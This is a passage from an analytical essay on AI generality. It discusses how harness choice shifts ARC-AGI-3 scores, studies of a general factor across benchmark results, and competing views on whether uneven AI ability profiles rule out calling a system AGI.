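| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | Between March and July | 0.43% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
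| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7% score. It was presumably the Provider Adapter, since the model scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the logical claim in the asymmetry objection. Anyone who inferred from its 7.8% on the games that it was weak at mathematics would have been badly wrong. Its scores on the older tests would not have predicted its result on the games, either. Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly more than Opus 5, which scored about four times as high as Sol on the games. A smaller model from November, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. One model can therefore score very differently on three tests of the same definition of intelligence.

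The sequence also fits the claim about order, since AI proved new theorems before it mastered the games. The gap between the two depends on the harness. With the Provider Adapter, a successor passed the test eight weeks after Sol's release, but in the standard harness no model had reached 100% by early December.

### How much of the failure was the harness?

OpenAI was puzzled that Sol could prove theorems and finish Pokémon FireRed but could not play simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to two features of ARC Prize's harness.

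First, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol's input included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, the harness kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the history. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 pictures. Some levels take a person about 50 actions, so by the end of one, the history no longer included the level's first pictures.

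OpenAI ran Sol again with its reasoning preserved and with "compaction", which summarizes older history instead of deleting it. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. On the public games, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and ARC Prize doesn't accept results on public games as evidence of progress, because developers can study those games. But the same model played the same games both times, so the 25-point gain is good evidence that the harness had lowered its score. Even when Sol could remember its own reasoning, it did worse than the average tester. The new settings closed 72% of the gap between Sol and the average tester's estimated 48%, but only 29% of the gap between Sol and 100%.

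This also casts doubt on some of ARC Prize's earlier diagnoses. When models finished a level without learning the game, ARC Prize attributed the failure to the models themselves. But a player that forgets its reasoning after every move would be expected to fail in the same way, so some of these may have been memory failures caused by the harness.

The two harnesses differ strongly, as GPT-6 Astra's results show when broken down by reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

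| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra thinking made a large difference in the standard harness but almost none in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, the adapter still scored 34 points higher than the standard harness's best result. The model presumably has little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the benefit may come from how the adapter handles the record of the game.

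The headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* nevertheless goes too far. As the article points out, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, so changing the model alone added 55 points. Moving Astra to OpenAI's preferred harness added another 37. Even in the standard harness, Astra scored well above the 38.3% that Sol reached in OpenAI's preferred one.

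That last comparison mixes semi-private and public games, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which are harder. It described the private games as significantly harder in its paper, but its current testing policy lists the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol did worse on the semi-private games, which is consistent with the paper.

### The case for a standard harness

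ARC Prize wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the person who wrote the software around it, called a harness. A harness can contain strategies for the games, or tools that its author chose after studying them. These would raise the model's score on this test without improving the model at anything else. People tested at the centre get no such help. A standard harness also gives every model the same prompt and interface, which makes their scores comparable. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to do the tasks under these conditions.

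ARC Prize supports this with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind, and ARC Prize then tested them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. ARC Prize concludes that success with a hand-built harness doesn't carry over to games its developers haven't seen.

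The example is weaker than it looks. TR87 isn't one of the three games the researchers worked with, so the 97.1% looks like a case where the harness did carry over. BP35 is also one of the hardest games for people, and only 2 of 14 participants finished it. The experiment does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and choose legal moves well enough to win, which rules out an inability to do either as the explanation for its zeros.

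OpenAI's settings differ from a hand-built harness because they contain no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a reply in which Chollet drew this distinction. He ruled out harnesses custom-made for the test but accepted general features available to every customer, provided that ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue", since developers offer different features. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

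The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that erases a model's thoughts after every move gives it a handicap that no participant had. The standard harness measures something narrower, how well a model decides what to write down for later use. This is still useful to measure, because anyone who uses a model without features that preserve its thoughts will depend on that skill. Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model, so a score on this test means little unless the harness is reported with it.

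### Is a full score proof of AGI?

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even once AI could finish the games. ARC Prize now accepts that, by its own measure, Astra surpassed people.

ARC Prize does not accept that GPT-6.2 Astra is an AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that. They have a fixed format, follow strict rules and always have a definite way to win, unlike most situations outside a test. TNW quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Despite its perfect score, Astra still repeatedly fails some of the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam, which supports this caution.

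Counting actions also covers only part of Chollet's definition. It measures how much experience of a game the model needed but leaves out everything the model learned in training, which the definition also puts in the denominator. By November, eight months after 25 of the games became public, three companies had models above 97%. They may have built better learners or trained their models on many similar games, and the scores don't show which. The count also excludes how much thinking a model does before each move. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

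Specialized systems can also score well. In the December competition results, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, though the two were tested on different private games. Entrants build their systems for the contest, so a high score doesn't imply that Tufa Labs' program could also translate a contract or prove a theorem. It is safer to infer such abilities from a general-purpose model's score, but only because other tests have already shown that the model can do many kinds of tasks.

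ARC Prize's refusal could be seen as moving the goalposts. When it published its human results, it said that we don't yet have AGI and called the data "the receipt". It also wrote that AGI will be here "when a system can learn like a human". Once a model matched people at learning the games, ARC Prize said the games were too limited to settle the matter, and it is now developing ARC-AGI-4.

The two positions are consistent if passing is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI can learn any skill as efficiently as a person can, so a system that fails these games isn't an AGI. A system that learns them might still be unable to learn other things. ARC Prize says it warned at launch that a full score would not prove AGI. The launch paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", and ARC Prize has changed its tests while keeping the same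 definition of AGI.

The charge has more force against the project's open-endedness. Nobody can test "any skill", so no number of passed tests would be enough unless ARC Prize specified in advance when it would stop. A reasonable rule would be to stop once nobody can devise a task that ordinary people learn easily and AI doesn't. Each new test would then be an honest attempt to find such a task, and AI's success at it would be some evidence of generality.

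ARC-AGI-4 may not fit that rule. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027 and will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Every ARC-AGI test so far has compared AI with members of the public who had no special training. If such people can also solve the new tasks, the standard will stay the same. If only unusually inventive people can, ARC Prize will have raised the human baseline, and a model could fail the new test while being as general as most of the people who took the earlier ones.

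## Do AI abilities rise together?

A model can do very well on ARC-AGI-1 and very badly on ARC-AGI-3. But across many models, scores on most tests rise and fall together. A model that scores higher than other models on science questions usually scores higher on programming too.

Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests in 1904. Psychologists summarise it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many tests. Researchers have since found a general factor among AI models. This matters for the asymmetry objection because, if abilities go together, failing at one is a stronger sign of failing at others.

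### From a table of scores to one dimension

To look for a general factor, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Tests use different scales, so the researcher converts each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that test's average. To find the correlation between two tests, the researcher multiplies each model's two converted scores and averages the products across all models. The correlation is 1 if the models' scores on the two tests lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

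The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of converted scores that varies most from model to model:

G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₖzₖ.

Here z₁ to zₖ are one model's converted scores on k tests, and v₁ to vₖ are weights whose squares add up to 1. Each converted score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is k. If G has a variance of λ, the first dimension's share of the variance is λ/k. When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, this comes to

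share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With twelve tests, the share is 8% if the tests are unrelated, 54% if every correlation is 0.5 and 81% if every correlation is 0.79.

This method is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside the variance unique to a single test, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable. When there are few models, chance can produce a large first dimension. Researchers check for this with parallel analysis, in which they generate many random tables of the same size and keep a dimension only if it is larger than the corresponding dimension in about 95% of them.

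### One large factor in several samples

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. The *ADELE technical blog* lists them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and found a dominant general factor. In March 2024, they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Because many were slight variants of one another, Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, and kept 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Looser rules for removing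 duplicates gave very similar results.

In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. The 591 AI models differed greatly in size, and larger ones tended to do better across tests, so the higher figure for AI doesn't mean that models are more general than people. A psychologist who tested toddlers and adults together would also expect a stronger general factor than among adults alone.

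Later studies used newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and attributed 75% of the variance to one factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The leaderboard lists many models at several reasoning settings, and 96 of these configurations had scores on all 12 of Zhu's chosen benchmarks. The first dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

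*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, 90%, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest, about half. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, included tests of video and computer use, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The wider range of tests may be one reason for the lower share.

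| Study | Systems | Tests | Share on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | About 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

All five studies found a large first dimension, but smaller dimensions are much less stable. *BenchScope* (2026) analyzed programming tests and found that only the first two dimensions were the same across different subsets of models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three to lists of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities.

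### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked and then declined. The pooled sample of 19 models mixes early models that were poor at everything with later ones that were good at everything, so Krakauer also analysed shorter periods. The first dimension accounted for 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024.

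The proposed explanation is that developers stopped improving their models in the same way. At first they all built larger networks and trained them on more text, which improved every ability at once. Later, some tuned models for programming, while others built models that reasoned at length before answering or used tools such as code interpreters. If one developer's models improve mainly at mathematics and another's at programming, the correlation between the two abilities falls.

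This is plausible, but seven models is a very small sample. If the true correlation between two tests were 0.85, about a third of samples of seven would give a correlation below 0.64 or above 0.94, so the fall from 92% to 77% could be chance. A statistical test found a turning point in early 2024, but Krakauer cautions that its successive samples shared nearly all their models. Saturation could also weaken the factor. Once most models score above 90% on an easy test, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, so the test's correlation with others falls even without specialisation. Zhu found 79.4% on newer benchmarks almost two years later, so there was still a strong factor, although the figures can't be compared directly because the tests differ.

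Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed, but the negative average correlation is no evidence that improving one ability harms another. Seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one test forces lower scores elsewhere. Five equally variable scores that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

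### Can one number predict the other scores?

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. Zhu used two kinds of test to check whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something that a general score does not, and the two kinds gave different results.

In the structural test, parallel analysis found no separate factor shared by the four economic benchmarks. The second dimension had a variance of 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data of the same size could produce.

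In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their average and then using three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The typical error fell by about 9%, from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. The three factors also gave better predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic work. These results come from linear methods. The average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the economic scores less well.

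The two tests give different results because a new factor has to stand out from chance in a sample of only 96 configurations, while a much weaker pattern can improve a prediction. A single number is therefore mostly enough to rank models, but it loses some useful information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale, also acknowledges that one model may be better at programming and another at understanding images.

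For example, models at one end of Epoch AI's second dimension were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's known emphasis on programming.

### Three models with the same weakness

None of these percentages compares a model with a person. Suppose three models take a mathematics test and a vision test, and the average person scores 40 on each.

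| | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Average person | 40 | 40 |

The models' scores lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 and the general factor accounts for 100% of the variance. Yet every model is above the human level in mathematics and below it in vision. The analysis can't show this because it first replaces each score with the distance from the average model's score. Adding 30 points to every vision score would bring all three models to at least the human level without changing the correlation.

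A general factor among models therefore doesn't imply that each model is equally strong across abilities. We can infer from Model C's mathematics score that C is probably better than A and B at vision, but not that it matches people at vision. The invented probabilities used earlier to test the asymmetry objection were about whether models that pass one test at a fixed standard also tend to pass another. In this example, the models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, yet every model passes one test and fails the other.

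A single model can't have a general factor, since a correlation requires differences between test-takers. Gignac and Szodorai nevertheless proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of positive correlations. A collection of weak chatbots could show AGI in that sense, which is very different from AGI in the sense of a system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general ability" and left open whether the models have intelligence or only expertise acquired in training.

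In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of six Google and OpenAI models, using about 19,500 test questions. All six models had similar profiles, with high estimates for factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and low estimates for planning and reasoning about objects. Averaged across the models, the estimates ranged from 5.59 for knowledge to 0.29 for keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The models' overall averages across abilities differed much less, from about 2.6 to 3.7. Prunty and colleagues didn't calibrate their scale against people, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is below the human level.

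*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) includes people as well as AI models. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both, so the paper fits four. As of late August 2026, the best models ranked above every human group on the science scale, including committees of experts, but below individual experts on the abstract puzzle scale. The science result partly reflects how much models can recall. On one set of chemistry questions, the expert baseline was 43%, while the best model scored 81%.

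### What makes the scores rise together?

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, because a company with more money and computing power would do better on every test.

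Pooling old and new models also makes abilities look more closely linked than they are. Suppose one old model scores 20 on test A and 30 on test B, and another scores 30 and 20. Two new models score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. Within each generation, the correlation is −1, because the model that is better at one test is worse at the other. Across all four models, it is about 0.95. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of this effect in tests that have few scores spread over a long period.

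The general factor remains when researchers remove the time trend. In Krakauer's data, the first dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, its share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall.

Model size also contributes to the pattern. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in earlier analyses largely reflects the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Positive correlations remained, so size can't explain the whole pattern either.

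Some benchmarks test similar things, but this explains only a small part of the correlation between scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category. Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, and a model that learns more of it may improve at law and chemistry without any single ability behind both. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about people. If each test draws on many small abilities, and the tests share some of them, a general factor appears even without a general ability.

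Abilities that nobody tests can't contribute to the factor. Zhu left the leaderboard's only image benchmark out of the main analysis because requiring a score on it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. Ilić and Gignac had no standard test of short-term memory for language models. Neither study tested whether a system can control a body or remember a week later what a user explained. The 79.4% therefore applies to abilities that developers and evaluators already measure, mostly through text.

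The general factor may or may not extend to tasks it was not based on. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. One part of that score, from a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2. That comparison used six models, which is too few to establish a separate visual ability, but the result is a reason for caution.

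### Why do the weak spots persist?

Whether AI abilities rise together depends partly on which ones developers can easily train. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Mathematics and programming suit this method unusually well because a program can easily check numerical answers or run code millions of times. It can't judge business plans or advice as reliably. Epoch AI notes that developers are also investing heavily in training environments for particular industries, which suggests that they don't expect practice in one field to carry over fully to the rest.

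Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, because a program can also check a count of coffee mugs. Perception is a separate problem. In one test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, the player searches boxes for a hidden token and should avoid boxes that can't contain it. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 with an added text description, although the text gave no new information. People did about equally well in both formats. GPT-5 could evidently plan the search but had trouble working from the picture. GPT-5 is now an old model, but perception was still the main source of error on Humanity's First Exam.

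Memory is hard to test for a different reason. Using a language model doesn't change its parameters, so it has no information from earlier requests unless the harness supplies it. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore gave the models a full record of past moves in the box game. With the same record, the average score of 11 human participants rose from 0.900 to 0.981, so forgetting had caused most of their errors. Several models did badly even with the record. The test couldn't be run without this change, but as a result it doesn't measure how well a model would remember unaided.

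A model can also imitate correct answers without learning the rule that produced them. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, on a million solutions, each a randomly scrambled board followed by a solving program's moves. The network learned to predict the next symbol, and so the next move.

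On 3,000 new boards, the network matched the solving program's moves exactly on 2,996, solved two by another route and failed on two. Memorised answers can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet when Bhatia gave the network a board that needed only one move, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

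The training data explains the failure. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million boards would probably contain none. Every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, but almost always after many earlier moves. A person who knew the goal would treat that board the same way whether it came at the start or after many moves. The network had learned to continue a typical solution, which works on nearly every scrambled board, but it hadn't learned to stop when the tiles are in order.

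Bhatia's network is tiny and was trained on only one kind of text, so we can't infer from the demonstration how often large models fail this way. But it does show that a model can score 99.9% on random examples and still fail the easiest cases. Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix this fault, but someone has to find it first, as with the ring attacks on KataGo.

### Are the gaps closing?

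An AI model can get closer to human performance in one ability while its abilities become more uneven. From Model A to Model C, the vision score goes from 30 points below the human score to 10 points below, but the gap between the model's two scores grows from 40 points to 60.

AI systems have been quickly closing the gaps where they trail people. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost nothing to full marks within eight months, although part of the rise came from a change of harness. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimated in August that models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist at long computer tasks. If recent trends continued, they would reach expert level on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028.

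These dates are uncertain. The data set contained only 6% of the possible scores, and four of the ten runs of the analysis reached a different solution, in which models were still below the average person on puzzles. Two of the three benchmarks that define the puzzle scale, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, also have little room left to measure further progress.

There is less evidence that the profiles themselves are becoming more even. The jaggedness index fell between two generations of Gemini, but on only two tasks. In the broader comparison by Prunty and colleagues, the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had its largest lead in planning, a common weakness among the models, scoring 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best. The models differed much less in knowledge and language, where all six were already strong. Reasoning about objects remained among the weakest abilities even for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

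The choice of tests makes it hard to tell how many gaps are left. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the tests people discuss may exaggerate the models' weaknesses. Tests can also miss weaknesses, as with Bhatia's puzzle, where 3,000 random boards showed almost no sign of the problem.

How quickly the remaining gaps close will depend on which of Epoch AI's two worlds is closer to the truth. If one ability lies behind most of the scores, better models should improve even at tasks nobody trained them for. If developers have to pay for each improvement separately, they will probably fix the weaknesses that drive customers away first, and the others could last for years.

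## Does an uneven profile count against general intelligence?

The best AI models still do badly at some things that people find easy. Researchers disagree about whether this stops a model from being generally intelligent, and they give five main answers:

- Yes, because a system that covers its weaknesses with its strengths only looks general.
- No, because no human is good at everything either.
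- Only the floor counts, and the peaks above it are a separate matter.
- The question is misguided, because generality is the wrong goal.
- It depends on which tasks the system will face.

Two cases from late 2026 illustrate these answers. In September, two executives said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, a business professor judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI.

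### Strengths that hide weaknesses

The argument that an uneven profile counts against general intelligence starts from capability contortions, which are workarounds such as pasting a client's whole correspondence into a model that can't store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues object that these workarounds create an illusion of generality. An onlooker credits the model with a memory it lacks and may then give it a project lasting several weeks, where the workaround fails.

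The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a related doubt in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the day OpenAI released Astra. He was impressed by how the model played the games of ARC-AGI-3. It wrote compact symbolic notes on how each game worked, including what each control did, and Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds models of this kind. But he did not accept the result as proof of AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. If he is right, games and proofs show only what the model does best.

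Todd argues that the gaps matter in practice because they can keep an AI from working independently. An AI with narrower abilities than a person's remains a tool that makes its users more productive. An AI that can do almost everything a person can do could act as an independent agent, which is more like adding workers than adding equipment. Even one missing ability can prevent this, because a person still has to supply it. Todd therefore concluded in early 2026 that AI was impressively general but not yet AGI, since it was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others.

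Some of Todd's examples were soon out of date. One was that the best models couldn't beat children at Pokémon, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a Pokémon game. The argument doesn't need these particular examples, as long as there are others.

The best reply is that people also use their strengths to cover their weaknesses. A forgetful lawyer keeps a diary, and nobody calls the lawyer's competence an illusion. Drexler's imagined expert who can't form long-term memories would be a poor choice to run a year-long project but is plainly intelligent. So a workaround doesn't by itself show that a system's generality is illusory. The workaround does have to work in practice, which an evaluator can test by giving the system the long project, with its usual harness, and seeing whether it finishes. If it finishes as reliably as a person would, it is hard to say what is illusory about its generality.

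### Twenty abilities and the median person

In a 2026 article in Nature, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that no human is good at everything, so a machine shouldn't need an even profile to count as generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject the idea of AGI, cite the article as an example of the claim that AGI has already arrived.

Few people would pass a test of general intelligence that required an even profile. Suppose an evaluator lists twenty abilities and requires a score above the human median on every one. If the abilities were independent, a person's chance of passing would be 0.5²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, so about 7,600 of the world's eight billion people would pass.

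Abilities are positively correlated, so the true number is much higher. If scores are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, each score can be treated as the sum of a general part, which is the same for all twenty abilities, and a specific part, which differs from one ability to the next. Both parts vary equally among people. A person is above the median on everything if the general part is larger than every specific shortfall. This requires the general part to be the largest of 21 random draws from the same distribution, and the chance of that is one in 21.

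| Correlation between each pair of abilities | Share of people above the median on all twenty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 18% |
| 1 | 50% |

The average correlation between people's scores on mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, so fewer than one person in twenty would pass this kind of test. A test that so few people pass can't be measuring what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence, so Chen and colleagues are right to object to it.

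Todd's complaint is harder to answer because Todd said AI is worse than almost all humans at some tasks, not just below the median. If "almost all" means 95%, such weaknesses are still fairly common among people. With twenty independent abilities, 64% of people would be in the bottom 5% on at least one, and with a correlation of 0.5, about a third would be. But if it means 99.9%, comparing AI with people no longer answers the complaint. At most 2% of people can be in the bottom 0.1% on at least one of twenty abilities, however the abilities are correlated, because twenty groups of 0.1% add up to 2%.

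Percentiles also don't show how much a person at the bottom can do. Someone in the bottom 5% at remembering names still learns the names of close colleagues. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which is different from having a poor memory. The human comparison therefore excuses a system that is as weak at some abilities as some people are, but not one that lacks an ability nearly everyone has.

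### A floor with peaks above it

Morris and colleagues judge a system's progress towards AGI by its weakest abilities. Its strongest abilities show where it is exceptional, but however strong they are, they don't make up for the weak ones. A "human-level" system can also match people on average and still have a mix of strengths and weaknesses unlike any person's.

A model that proves new theorems but miscounts coffee mugs has both a high peak and a low point, and neither cancels the other. Morris and colleagues think that systems with high enough peaks could transform society long before their floor reaches AGI. But they think a model whose floor is still at the "Emerging" level is less likely to have large effects, even with great strengths, because it probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to use those strengths.

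The difficulty is deciding how high the minimum score on each ability has to be. If a person were tested on twenty abilities, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, their lowest score would on average be 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, around the 9th percentile. The Competent level of the Levels of AGI framework is far above that if it is treated as a minimum for every ability.

Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people, not individuals, partly because individuals' abilities are so uneven. That comparison is sensible for judging whether AI could take over any job from whoever does it now, but it is too strict for judging whether a system is generally intelligent in the way that people are. A better minimum for general intelligence would be near the bottom of the normal human range, which most people would meet but a system with no lasting memory would not.

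A performance floor also measures a system at only one point in time. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unevenness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it is bad at. How long a weakness lasts therefore matters too. An adult who has never learned to swim is not less intelligent for it, but if the same adult took lessons for years and still couldn't swim, we would start to suspect a missing ability. Likewise, a gap that a model closes after a little practice is weak evidence against its generality, if generality means the ability to learn, while a gap that persists through several generations of deliberate training is stronger evidence.

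### Are humans general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think all this effort addresses the wrong question. They distinguish two meanings of the claim that humans are general. One is that an ordinary educated person can plan, move about, reason and recognize objects, and the other is that people can specialize in whatever they choose, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues regard both as circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then presents humans as the model of it. People can't echolocate as some animals do, for example, and on this view they feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

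A useful definition, they argue, must be feasible, consistent with its own wording and possible to assess. They find that the well-known definitions fail:

- Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment.
- *A Definition of AGI* is not consistent, because it calls a system general for matching humans, who aren't.
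- OpenAI's definition is not assessable, because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to surpass humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. The main measure would be how quickly a system learns a new task. Animals adapted to one way of life usually beat generalists at it, and markets similarly reward firms that specialize, so Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized AI to do better too. An uneven profile would count against a system only if it scored low on an important task and couldn't learn that task quickly.

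Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither. But in ordinary use, "general" seldom means "unlimited". A general practitioner doesn't perform brain surgery, and nobody considers the title a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues expect critics to call their complaint semantic, and respond that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a field. That is a good reason to choose a different goal, but a weaker reason to refuse to say how broad an existing system is.

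Their replacement definition also has a problem they find in OpenAI's. An evaluator can measure how long a system takes to learn one task. But to show that the system can learn "anything important", the evaluator needs a list of important tasks, someone to decide what belongs on it, and a way to keep it up to date.

### General over which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* treats "this system is an AGI" as an incomplete statement, like "this town is ten miles away". To complete it, the speaker has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task arises, a measure of performance, and limits on time, computing power, memory and the use of tools. Without these, a claim of AGI is undefined rather than false. People, too, do well on the mix of tasks that their environment and culture have prepared them for, and badly on others, such as arithmetic with very long numbers.

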